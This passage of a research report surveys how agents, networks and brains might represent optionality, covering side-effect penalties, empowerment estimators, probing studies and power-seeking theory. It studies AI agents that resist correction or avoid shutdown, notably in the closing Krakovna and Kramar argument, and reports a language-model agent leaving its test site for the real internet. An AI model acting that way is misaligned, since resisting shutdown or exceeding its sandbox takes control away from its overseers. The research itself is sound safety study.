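(1 − p) × the average reward at s + p × the average of V_R(s)

with a discount of (1 − p)γ. Both averages are over the possible reward functions R. This extends the earlier argument about late goals to any number of steps, and the future-task bonus is approximately the case where each reward function pays for a single state. The formula rewards gains in attainable value, so it doesn't justify AUP's penalty on them. That penalty rests on the separate concern that an agent might gain options by resisting correction.

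### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

Another way to avoid computing values for all pairs is to use only a few reward functions. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried this in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The levels are random and have billions of possible states.

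The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, learned to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, so nobody had to specify what the agent should protect. Another network trained for a million steps to estimate Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s under this reward. The agent then trained on its actual task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty of

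λ × |Q(s,a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

for each action. The weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training.

Each level contained green cells that the task reward ignored. At the end of a run, Turner and colleagues measured how far the green cells were from the arrangement they would have had if left alone. For each task, they generally used four sets of eight levels, with five training runs per set. They tested each agent on its training levels. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

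| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The size of the effect depended on the levels. When Turner and colleagues repeated the first task in a separate comparison of settings, the default agent had just over half the usual side effects and 98% of the usual reward.

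A simpler method, which penalises any change from the starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, but its agents earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned none. AUP did better there because it hardly penalises changes that the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate.

The trained agent doesn't need the penalty to act, so its network must have learned something that steers it away from damage. That could be as simple as leaving green cells alone. Turner and colleagues did not look for a representation of options inside the network.

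### Do values for different rewards share a common factor?

Turner and colleagues suspect that one reward function was enough because the best attainable values under different reward functions are strongly correlated. An action that lowers one value would then usually lower most of them. They suggest this correlation might also explain why Schaul and colleagues' network could learn regularities across value functions. A factor shared by these values would resemble the leading factor of a table of goal values, which a network with short state vectors has to keep.

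In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave everyday reasons to expect a correlation. For example, death ends every project, and being faster helps with most of them. He said he had no formal explanation when he first proposed AUP, and that he began his work on POWER to find one.

Turner's thesis gives further evidence from the Box gridworld, where five random reward functions were enough to protect the box. He argues that without a correlation, it would take an enormous number of random reward functions to find one that resembled the true goal.

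But a reward function can reveal a loss even if it doesn't resemble the true goal. Suppose the agent can wait on any square of the five-square maze, each square has an independent random reward, and the discount is close to 1. The agent then goes to the best square it can reach. Dropping off the ledge lowers the value it can attain whenever the best of the five squares is above the ledge, which is true for three in five reward functions. With five random reward functions, the chance that none of them detects the loss is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

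Every reward function assigns at least as high a value to being above the ledge as to being below it, because every square reachable from below is also reachable from above. Breaking a vase is similar, since an agent with an intact vase can always break it later. These cases support a common factor for destructive actions, but not for every comparison between states. If an agent must choose between two locked rooms with five squares each, half of the reward functions assign a higher value to one room and half to the other, so no common factor ranks one above the other. Half the time, a single reward function would also fail to show the loss from entering a given room.

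Independent random rewards become less sensitive to lost options as the world grows. Ten vases have 1,024 combinations of broken and intact. If each combination has a random reward between 0 and 1, breaking the first vase lowers the best attainable reward by only about 0.001 on average, because the 512 combinations still reachable almost certainly include a very good one. Turner and colleagues stopped using such rewards in SafeLife for a different reason: their values would take too much experience to learn.

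*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) proves that if the probability of each transition is the product of a short feature vector for the state and action and another for the next state, the best action values for every reward function are weighted sums of the same features. Sharing features is weaker than sharing a common factor, because the weights can differ so much between reward functions that a state is good under one and bad under another. The result is also of little use in a deterministic maze, where the vectors need at least as many entries as there are squares the agent can enter.

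The SafeLife results may have other explanations. The autoencoder's number captures some prominent difference between views of the game, perhaps how many cells are alive. If so, destroying green cells would change the value of this reward even if most other values stayed the same. As a check, Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a coarse image. This reduced side effects by 48% when new cells appeared at random, but only slightly or not at all in the other tasks, which suggests that the choice of reward matters. However, they list a penalty weight of 0.001 for this version, a hundredth of the final weight in the main version. The weaker penalty might explain the difference, unless the pixel sums were large enough to make up for it.

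The agent might also do less damage simply because the penalty makes it more cautious. At high penalty weights, the agent stops moving altogether. But at the default weight it still earned most or all of the usual reward, and in the task with more green cells its runs lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 without a penalty, so it did less damage in more time. Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may have guided learning, since agents learned faster with it in some tasks. That could explain the higher reward but not, by itself, why the agents spared the green cells.

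Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary reward functions worked less well than one. If values share a common factor, averaging over more reward functions should make it easier to detect. But this test kept the autoencoder's output at a single number, and their method turns a single number into a reward by using it directly or multiplying it by a positive constant. The extra reward functions were therefore the same goal learned again by more networks. The result isn't evidence against a common factor, though it leaves unexplained why training more networks on the same goal worked less well. They did not measure the correlation between values for different reward functions, which would be the direct test.

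### Whose options, and what came next

These penalties protect what the agent can do, but a broken vase matters because people wanted it. In the AXRP interview, Turner replied that what people can do is much harder to measure. He argued that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the agent and it can still do what they want. *Be Considerate* (2021) also notes that the future-task bonus depends on whether the agent itself can complete tasks. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the same concern about both future tasks and AUP. It gives limiting harm to the recipient of care priority over other objectives.

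By 2021, Turner had less hope that a limit on impact could make very capable AI safe. He expected competition to push developers to relax the limit until one of them went too far.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that can't see the full state. His agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact penalty is

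(1/k) × the sum over k utilities u of |expected u before the action − expected u after it|

where the expectations depend on what the agent believes about the hidden state. For a game with one round, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy lets a person decide whether the agent acts, and keeps this penalty at zero. But the utilities in this game describe a single state, such as whether the off switch still works, instead of the best values the agent could obtain later. They measure options only if the designer builds those options into them, whereas the earlier methods obtained them from learned values.

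Work on tool-using agents has taken another approach to irreversible actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists as earlier work both relative reachability and a method that learns which actions are reversible from the order in which observations usually occur. But the training methods it compares come from research on learning from negative examples, not from sums of values over many goals.

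## What has been found inside trained agents and navigating brains?

Researchers who penalised side effects calculated an agent's options from its values but did not look for them inside its network. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They trained a network to estimate potential empowerment from recorded runs, and compared its estimates with estimates based on the kind of contrastive features that goal-reaching agents learn.

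### A network trained to estimate empowerment

Empowerment depends on how much an agent's choices determine its future, but a recording doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. Garg and colleagues therefore define 50 artificial skills and learn where each would lead.

One part of the network predicts p^z(s⁺|s), the discounted share of future time that an agent following skill z from state s would spend in state s⁺. It can learn this from single recorded steps, because the occupancy from one state is γ times the occupancy from the next, plus 1 − γ for the current state itself. Another part chooses actions for each skill, and training pushes it towards actions that make the skills' futures easier to tell apart. A penalty keeps these actions close to the recorded ones. The estimate for a state is then

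Ê(s) = the average over skills z and futures s⁺ of log [ p^z(s⁺|s) / the average of p^z′(s⁺|s) over all 50 skills z′ ]

To compute this, the network turns future states into vectors and treats each skill's future as a round cloud of vectors. The estimate is zero if all 50 clouds coincide, because the skills are then indistinguishable, and log2(50), or 5.64 bits, if the clouds are far apart.

In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the empowerment estimate peaks at the two corridor junctions and falls in dead ends and corners. In a football arena, it peaks around the ball, where the robot can approach the ball, dribble it or walk away. The estimate rises when a robot arm grips a block but drops while the arm carries it, because the gripper has to stay closed. Garg and colleagues judged these results by eye, since nobody can compute the true empowerment in environments like these.

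The robot can walk from any part of the maze to any other, so the total number of states it can reach is the same everywhere. The maze map therefore does not show this total. It could still resemble a discounted count, but the study did not compare the two.

A second maze contains teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, and the estimate collapses at their entrances. A discounted reachability count would probably not fall as far, because the agent can't control where it lands but can walk on from there, for 99 steps on average at the study's discount of 0.99. True potential empowerment need not collapse either, since a skill can react to where the agent lands. The estimate may collapse because a single round cloud poorly describes a future that splits between several exits. The same maze has a walled-off pocket that the agent can enter only by a chance teleport and can never leave.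 A reachability count would be very low there, so the pocket would be a good place to compare the measures, but the study doesn't discuss the estimate inside it.

The estimate also depends on what the recorded agent did. In one set of football recordings, the robot dribbled the ball in nearly every run that came near it. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty for unusual actions ten times stronger, the robot dribbled near the ball whichever skill it used, and the estimate there went from a peak to a dip. The robot had as many options as before, but the skills learned in training no longer included them.

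### What ordinary contrastive features gave

Garg and colleagues adapted four existing methods to the same recordings for comparison. One of them uses contrastive features like those of the goal-reaching critics that Eysenbach and colleagues introduced. It learns one score for how likely a future state is after a given state and action, and another that leaves out the action. The difference between the two scores estimates

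log [ p(s⁺|s,a) / p(s⁺|s) ]

and a small extra network learns the average of this difference for each state. The resulting map was reasonable but noisy, and it captured only the coarser trends. The other three methods did worse. One gave almost every state the maximum, for example.

This is the best available evidence on whether features of the kind used for reaching goals contain something like optionality, but it is weak either way. The extra network learned to output the average, so finding the coarse trends shows that they can be recovered from the scores, but not that the features make them explicit. The noise doesn't show that the features lack the information either, because this method measures the influence of one recorded action, whereas the main method measures the influence of 50 skills chosen to differ. A single joint movement has little effect on where a walking robot will be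 a hundred steps later, so there is less to measure. The contrastive networks were also smaller, with two layers of 256 units instead of three of 512.

Garg and colleagues then froze their own estimator and used it to guide a contrastive goal-reaching agent as it explored. The agent received a bonus for its actions that depended on the highest empowerment estimate anywhere on the run, so it didn't lose the bonus by leaving a high-empowerment state. It did better than an agent without the bonus in five of nine combinations of task and recordings, and about as well in the other four. Each result averages five training runs at the best of three bonus weights. An agent that already sought out places with many options would probably have gained less from the bonus.

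Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, rewarded agents for empowerment, which is even closer to a reachability count. Their main gridworld is deterministic and lets the agent wait, so empowerment there is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a given number of steps. At 32 steps, almost every square had the same empowerment. To avoid this, they added up empowerment over many horizons, gave less weight to longer ones, and used the total as the only reward in a first round of training.

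The experimenters then trained the agents to reach goals. With simple learning algorithms, the agents needed less experience than agents that had skipped the first round. The first round gave no clear benefit with proximal policy optimisation, a stronger algorithm, but with deep Q-learning it made agents learn faster and end at a higher level. These agents acted on a measure of how many states they could reach, but the experimenters computed it for them. The experiments tested how quickly the agents learned and did not examine what their networks encoded.

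### From robot assistants to language models

The contrastive method began in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), where Vivek Myers and four colleagues trained a simulated robot to help a person by increasing the person's effective empowerment, without working out what the person wanted. The robot learns the same two kinds of score, one with the person's latest action and one without it, and earns a reward when the difference between them is large for the futures that follow.

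In tests, the robot played the cooking game Overcooked with a partner that had learned to imitate human players. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
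| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The earlier method, which estimates empowerment from how widely random behaviour spreads, did worse than a robot that acted at random. The contrastive robot beat the random one in every kitchen, so its features contained enough information about the partner's influence to be useful, though the scores don't show how accurate the estimates were. No real people took part, and the robot tracked its partner's options instead of its own.

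Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted the same idea to language models that act through text, for example by browsing websites. A separate network turns transcripts of what the agent saw and did into vectors and learns the two scores. In small text games, where they could also compute effective empowerment directly, the estimates ranked states much as the direct values did (Spearman correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). In a grid with boxes, empowerment was lowest when fixed boxes enclosed the agent, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could push the boxes.

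Text makes it hard to decide what counts as a state. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a method that counts distinct strings treats them as two states. When Song and colleagues rephrased the observations in the grid game, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits on average, while their network was off by 0.05.

They also removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The estimated empowerment of typing correct login details averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for incorrect ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the approximation has some bias, but the difference is consistent with a sudden increase in the number of pages the agent could open and change. The difference was statistically significant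 for passwords but not for usernames, probably because a correct username is useless without the password.

However, high estimated empowerment did not always mean useful control. The model Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smallest ones invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Their estimated empowerment was higher than that of better models because their actions affected what they saw next.

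Song and colleagues use a network separate from the agent, working only from transcripts, to compute what they describe as a measure of the agent's optionality. Their results therefore show what an observer can recover from an agent's behaviour. The language models could have produced that behaviour without representing their own options.

### Probing networks for what they can reach

An agent trained to increase its own empowerment has a stronger reason to represent its options. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) analyses agents that practise many skills while a second network, the discriminator, guesses from the agent's starting state and later state which skill it used. The discriminator turns the starting state into a forward vector and the later state into a backward vector.

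They prove that two starting states get the same forward vector if the agent can bring about the same futures from both, even if the actions have different labels. The colours on a wall don't affect the forward vector, for example. The proof assumes that the vectors contain only what the discriminator needs. Backward vectors depend on how the agent could have reached a state. Suppose a door is open half the time and locked the other half, and the agent finds out which only when it arrives. The two states have the same backward vector because the agent reaches them in the same ways, but their forward vectors differ because the open door gives the agent much more control over what happens next.

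This is close to encoding optionality, but the forward vector represents which futures are available, not how many. Open doors to a library and a kitchen could offer equally many options and still have different forward vectors. An experimenter would need a further read-out to recover the number.

Bastankhah and colleagues fit a linear read-out to features learned in a maze, where the input included five extra dimensions of random noise. The read-out recovered the agent's coordinates almost perfectly. This shows that position can be decoded from the features, but a network can encode position without encoding how many states the agent can reach.

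Other studies look for a representation of the maze itself. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) examines transformers, the type of network behind language models, that write out a route through a maze. Linear read-outs of the network's activity at a single point in the text, the marker where the route begins, predicted which of the four sides of every square were open. The experimenters could reconstruct whole mazes from these predictions, but they tested only whether the maze could be decoded.

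*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features represented a single connection, such as the one between squares (4,4) and (4,5). The paper goes beyond decoding and concludes that the networks use such features to solve the maze. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the networks could also reason with more of these features active than had ever been active in training.

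A network that encodes every connection has already done part of the counting. Let c_ab be 1 if squares a and b connect and 0 if there is a wall between them. The number of squares one step from a is

N_1(a) = the sum over neighbouring squares b of c_ab

so if linear read-outs recover the connections, adding them up gives a linear read-out of the one-step count. A dead end scores 1 and a junction scores 3 or 4. This doesn't work for two steps. A square c beyond b is within reach only if c_ab and c_bc are both 1, and no weighted sum of the two can express that condition. The network could therefore encode the whole maze without computing how many squares are within two steps, let alone ten.

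*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to probing a goal-reaching agent for what it can reach. The agents studied navigate by sight to a given point or object. Their internal features encoded which locations were reachable, whether the target was visible and how far the agent had come from its starting point. Switching off critical individual neurons changed the agents' behaviour dramatically.

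The agents avoid obstacles by using information about where they can go without hitting something. An agent that loses this information may walk into a wall whether or not it ever counted its options. An experimenter testing for a count would have to change the encoded number while leaving the information about obstacles intact.

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point while sensing only their own movement. These agents, too, formed maps in their memories, although their networks had no component designed for mapping. An experimenter could use a good enough map to work out where the agent can go, just as they could use the transition models that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent's choices.

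Some features vary from place to place for reasons unrelated to how many states the agent can reach. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) analyses a contrastive agent that explores in search of a single goal. In a simplified version without a neural network, the agent begins by treating every state as a possible goal. When it visits a state that isn't the goal, that state's vector becomes less similar to the goal's. The analysis suggests that in a neural network this change would also spread to nearby states. A read-out fitted to these vectors could therefore pick up where the agent has been, which is the same confound as in partly learned successor features.

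No published study seems to have directly probed a goal-reaching network for a count of reachable states, over any horizon. Researchers could use the read-outs and interventions of Dwivedi and colleagues to study the number of reachable locations instead of the locations themselves. They would need to test the read-out in buildings it had not been fitted to.

### Predictive maps in the hippocampus

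The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular location. Place cells also encode where the animal is about to go (*A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*). To explain this, Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the hippocampus stores a successor representation. In this account, each cell encodes how much time the animal can expect to spend at that cell's location in the near future (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*).

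*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* describes a successor representation as a table, in which one row would correspond to the activity of all the place cells at one moment. Exact rows for a single policy all add up to the same total, so overall activity would be the same at a crossroads as in a dead end. A researcher looking for optionality would have to examine how the activity is spread over the cells.

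The spread would also reflect the animal's habits. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* applies the idea to the subiculum, a neighbouring region that receives signals from the hippocampus. It reports that successor features built from place cells and trained on the paths of real rodents closely resemble subicular responses in three sets of recordings, two electrical and one based on calcium imaging. The study used real paths because rodents tend to run along walls and linger in corners. A map trained on those paths predicts a lot of time in corners, even though an animal in the middle of the floor has more directions to choose from. The resemblance between the model and the recordings doesn't show that the animals use the representation to judge their options.

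### Streets in Soho

One brain-imaging study did test whether brain activity tracks the number of options a person has. Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, taught 24 people the layout of 26 streets in Soho, London. The participants studied maps and photographs for a week, then took a two-hour guided tour. The next day they lay in a scanner and watched ten films of walks through the area. In five of the films, they were given a series of destinations and indicated the best direction before each junction. In the other five, they pressed buttons as instructed. The filmed routes were fixed, and about half of the turns in the navigation films were detours.

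Javadi and colleagues described each stretch of street with three numbers. Degree is the number of other stretches that connect to it, so it is the one-step reachability count. Closeness is 1 divided by the total distance to all other stretches. It ranks stretches in the same order as the discounted reachability count when the discount is close to 1. Betweenness is the number of shortest routes that pass through the stretch.

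When participants entered a new street while navigating, activity in the right posterior hippocampus was higher if the street had more connections (a higher degree) than the last one, and lower if it had fewer. This effect was detected during navigation (t = 4.24, P = 0.0003) but not in the films without navigation (t = 1.17, P = 0.25). The new street's degree had no detectable effect on its own. Because the range of changes was narrow, the analysis recorded only whether the number of connections rose, fell or stayed the same. The finding therefore doesn't show that the hippocampus encodes how many connections a street has.

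The evidence for closeness was weaker. Activity in the right anterior hippocampus followed the change in closeness, but only when the analysis included all three measures. The effect disappeared when the analysis controlled for how far participants could see along the street or how near the street was to the edge of Soho. If the hippocampus tracks options here, the evidence is stronger for the streets immediately available than for how quickly a person could reach the whole neighbourhood.

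Participants could not have relied on counting the side streets on screen. When Javadi and colleagues showed the films to new viewers, those trained on the area could tell whether the number of connections had changed, but those who had never learned it could not do so reliably. The change in the number of connections was also unrelated to the change in distance to the goal, and no visual feature they measured explained the effect. These extra checks used a more lenient statistical threshold than the main result.

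Javadi and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus simulates possible paths throughout a journey, and that its activity rises when there are more paths to simulate. If so, the scanner detected the effort of recalling the streets one by one. The number of streets would affect how much work the hippocampus does, but the hippocampus needn't represent that number separately in a form that other parts of the brain can use.

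A different region, the lateral prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, responded when a detour forced participants to plan again. Its activity increased with the total number of connections on the streets just beyond the next junction, as expected if people search all the next options before looking further ahead. The effect disappeared when the total also included streets beyond a second junction, so participants seem to have searched only a short way ahead.

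These are correlations in one group of people and one neighbourhood, and the experimenters did not alter brain activity to see whether choices changed. The participants also knew their destination before they chose a direction, so they had no reason in this task to prefer streets with more connections.

### Preparing for goals that might come later

People may also learn routes to goals they aren't currently pursuing. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, propose that someone walking to a café also imagines how to get from there to the grocery shop, and stores the result for later. They call this multitask preplay. In their model, an agent replays its experience with one goal, simulates detours to other goals nearby, and trains a goal-conditioned value function on the simulations.

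In grid-world experiments with 100 people each, participants first learned routes to certain objects and then had to fetch an object near one of those routes. In one experiment, a shortcut opened before the test, so the shortest route was 55 steps, compared with 61 for the route that followed a familiar path. Participants still reused part of a familiar path 63% of the time, compared with 39% for a model that plans every route from scratch with depth-first search and 99.5% for the preplay model.

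Response times also suggested that participants had prepared. They began moving sooner from a place on a familiar route than from an unfamiliar one, even when the familiar place was further from the new object (56 steps instead of 44). In another experiment, they were faster at the point where they had to leave a familiar route, even if nobody had told them during training what they would later have to fetch. In a larger world based on the game *Minecraft*, knowing the goal in advance made almost no difference to how often people reused old paths (67.1% when they knew and 67.3% when they didn't).

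Carvalho and colleagues call their evidence indirect. Some people might reuse a familiar path because an unfamiliar one seems risky, and response times only roughly indicate how much someone has planned. The results also concern routes to particular goals, and someone could have prepared a route to each of five shops without knowing that there were five.

In the same tests, agents using ordinary universal value functions never reached the new object after the shortcut opened, because they had no experience of the part of the maze around it. A count of reachable states based on their values would be unreliable there, since people and the preplay model could reach the object.

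Preplay needs a way to identify which other goals are available. In a further experiment with artificial agents, Carvalho and colleagues supplied a list of the subtasks available in each state. The preplay agent used the list to choose which goals to simulate, and it did better than the other agents in 10,000 new environments. Counting the entries would have given the number of available subtasks, but the algorithm never needed that number.

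## Would such a representation be a concept of optionality?

If a read-out predicts the reachability count from a network's features, the agent may have a concept of optionality, or it may only have a feature that happened to correlate with the count in the mazes tested. Researchers who look for beliefs in language models face the same problem. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for calling an internal state a genuine representation. They include accuracy, coherence (which includes giving the same answer when a question is rephrased), and use, meaning that altering the state systematically changes the model's output. A read-out fitted only for accuracy can pick up a property that merely coincides with truth in a tidy dataset, and many structures that aren't beliefs are coherent.

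### What a concept would require

A concept of optionality should be a single variable whose value in a given state doesn't depend on the agent's goal. If, from the same spot, the features give three reachable rooms when the agent is heading for the kitchen and seven when it is heading for the attic, the network has no single number for how many rooms can be reached from there.

The variable should also carry over to new environments. A feature that marks the lower side of a ledge in a familiar maze predicts the number of reachable states perfectly there, but it will not reflect how a locked door changes that number in another maze.

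Altering the variable should change the agent's choices. Baker and colleagues describe a standard case from neuroscience, in which researchers changed a monkey's judgements about which way dots were moving by interfering with a brain area that responds to motion. They also point out that if any state that carries information is a representation, nothing can count as a misrepresentation. This suggests testing whether the encoded number can be wrong. If someone locks a door behind the agent without the agent noticing, the number should stay high and the agent should act as if the door were open until it finds out.

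Finally, the variable should track choice and not mere coverage, so it should rank the hub, with its three exits, above the forced corridor.

| Learner | One variable across goals | New environments | Changes choices | Tracks choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value network that multiplies a state vector by a goal vector | Met, for the average goal value | Untested | Untested | Unmet |
| Undivided value network | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
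| Forward–backward network | Not guaranteed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Contrastive critic with two vectors | Met, but for how typical a state's future is | Untested | Untested | Unmet |
| Robot that plans for its next task | Met | Partly | Met, by design | Untested |

The robot comes closest because its designers built the average over tasks into its planner. It handled new arrangements of objects, but only for a known list of tasks. No learner in the table both developed such a variable by practising one goal at a time and was shown to choose differently when that variable was altered.

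Learning the goal late would meet the last requirement only if the goal also required the agent to stay there. Suppose the agent must move to the hub or to the start of the forced corridor before it learns its goal, which is equally likely to be any of the thirteen states beyond them. If the agent only has to arrive, the corridor is the better choice because its goal values add up to 5.86, compared with 2.7 for the hub. Now suppose the agent earns its reward for time spent at the goal, scaled so that a whole run there is worth 1. The hub's sum is still 2.7, but the corridor's drops to 0.9, however long the corridor is, because the agent can't stop before the end. The hub is then the better choice. Late goals that only require arrival therefore give an agent a reason to represent coverage, but not choice.

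### For and against an implicit concept

Agents may acquire the concept without anyone training it into them, because a single number per state helps with every goal at once. In the five-square maze, a network that predicted each of the table's twenty-five values using only the average for the agent's current square would account for 37% of the variation between them. Without the ledge, it would account for only 7%. So learning such a number helps a network much more in a world with irreversible moves than in a maze where the agent can always walk back.

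But the number may be a by-product of the architecture. It can be read out from a network with separate state and goal vectors whether or not the network uses it. Switching to a network that processes state and goal together could remove this read-out without changing what the agent can do.

The average also depends on the training goals. Suppose training only sends the agent to squares 4 and 5, below the ledge. Its average goal value is then 0.86 on square 3 and 0.95 on square 4, so the average rises when the agent drops off the ledge. That is correct for these goals, but the agent has also lost access to three squares, so it would be odd to call the average a concept of optionality.

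An agent that knows its goal also doesn't need to know how many states it can reach in order to act. The saving in the five-square maze concerns how easily a network can learn its values, which is a reason to expect a shared factor in the features but not to expect that factor to influence decisions. The case that the agent encodes an implicit concept of optionality is therefore much stronger than the case that it uses one.

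### Objections to averaging over goals

Most measures in use average or sum over goals, and it is fair to ask why anyone should trust the result. Suppose five friends each write a film title on a slip of paper and draw one slip from a hat. You may either remove one slip or add two for a film of your choice. Which option gives you more power over the choice of film?

You should remove a film if it is the only one you wouldn't enjoy, and add slips for it if it is the only one you would. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses another version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can do what people want, which is to predict which situations an agent is more likely to choose. However we rank every pair of situations, some distribution of goals makes the agent less likely to choose the higher-ranked one. This is true even if we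 consider only distributions that favour no outcome over another, rule out no set of goals and exclude indifference to everything.

The measures in this report split over the hat as well:

| Measure | Remove a slip | Add two slips |
|---|---|---|
| Value if four films are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Value if one film is worth 1 and four are worth 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Sum of goal values | 1.25 | 2.14 |
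| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment | 0.32 bits | 0.19 bits |

The sum of goal values favours adding slips because each goal is as narrow as possible, counting one state as success and all others as failure. If an agent trained on such goals were later given the task of avoiding one bad state, what it had learned about which positions are good could mislead it.

One reply is to avoid averaging. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* proposes that one state is at least as powerful as another when every future available from the second is also available from the first, or equivalently when the first is worth at least as much under every utility function. Measures consistent with this order can rank two states differently only when the order doesn't compare them. A rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel may be such a pair.

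This is a good way to find uncontroversial cases, but with discounting it doesn't rank any two different states of the same maze. Under a utility function that rewards only time on square 4, an agent already there does better than one on square 3, which arrives a step later. Square 3 therefore can't dominate square 4, even though an agent on square 3 can reach everything below the ledge. The paper mainly compares the same person in the same state under different amounts of influence from an adviser, where this problem doesn't arise.

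Tarsney's version works better for mazes because it compares final outcomes and ignores when they happen. If the agent can finish on any square it can reach, square 3 offers every outcome that square 4 does and three more. If no two squares tie for best, an agent with random goals then strictly prefers square 3 in three cases out of five and is indifferent in the other two. Tarsney also considers an order that allows outcomes to be relabelled. This order ranks the hub above the forced corridor because the best of the four possible end states can be reached from the hub three times out of four.

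The designers of a goal-reaching agent choose a distribution over goals when they set up training, so the researcher doesn't have to invent one. This answers the usual objection if the average over that distribution is used only to describe how well placed the agent is for the work it was trained to do. The objection still applies if someone claims that the same average measures the agent's power in general.

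Another objection is that optionality, taken literally, can only fall over a lifetime. This is true of the undiscounted reachability count, which can't rise along any path, but not of a discounted count. Anything a person can still reach at forty was also reachable when she was born, because her life up to forty was one of the lives open to her. By the undiscounted count, a newborn would therefore have more options than any adult, and training as a surgeon would never add any. But walking from square 1 to square 3 of the maze raises the discounted count from 3.10 to 3.42, and a surgeon can save a patient this afternoon, which a newborn can't do for decades. The newborn's total also assumes that she will follow the best possible policy for each goal, including policies she has no idea how to follow.

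We also shouldn't expect an agent that represents its options to keep them open forever. An agent with a distant goal may first move to a junction, where its discounted count of reachable states rises, and then go down a dead end to reach its goal. The count can therefore be low at the end of a successful run.

Counting states has a further problem, which Thorstad (2026) illustrates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with a place called Dreamland. He starts with a small environment from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Their theorems imply that most reward functions favour the rooms, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough,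 the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, so their number is little help in predicting whether it would go there. In that case, the number of states is also little help in predicting whether it would accept shutdown.

For a goal-reaching agent, the answer depends on its goals. If the agent will soon have to go to one of three rooms next to the hub, then before the agent's first move the hub is worth 0.81 and Dreamland is worth nothing, whether Dreamland has ten states or ten million. A network that encoded the raw number of states would encode the wrong thing for this task. Dreamland would make a good test maze because it separates a count of all states from a count of the ones that matter to the agent.

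### Representing options and valuing them

A monk who takes permanent vows may understand how many other lives he is giving up. He represents his options but doesn't value them enough to keep them. An agent can also keep its options open without representing them.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, provide a clear example of the second case, though they were asking a different question, whether a trained agent would avoid being shut down in a new situation. They assume that training leaves the agent with a goal of its own, which they treat as a reward function picked at random from all those that fit its behaviour in training. In the game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training, so both "get the coin" and "go to the far end" fit the agent's behaviour. They also assume that no state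 from training can be reached from the new situation, that rewards are never negative and that the discount factor is close to 1.

Suppose the agent could keep returning to any of n states if it stayed on, but its goal makes shutdown the best choice. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than each of the n states. If we swap its reward with that of one of the n states, we get a different goal under which the agent avoids shutdown. The new goal fits the training behaviour just as well, because none of these states appeared in training. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals (90% if n is nine) lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

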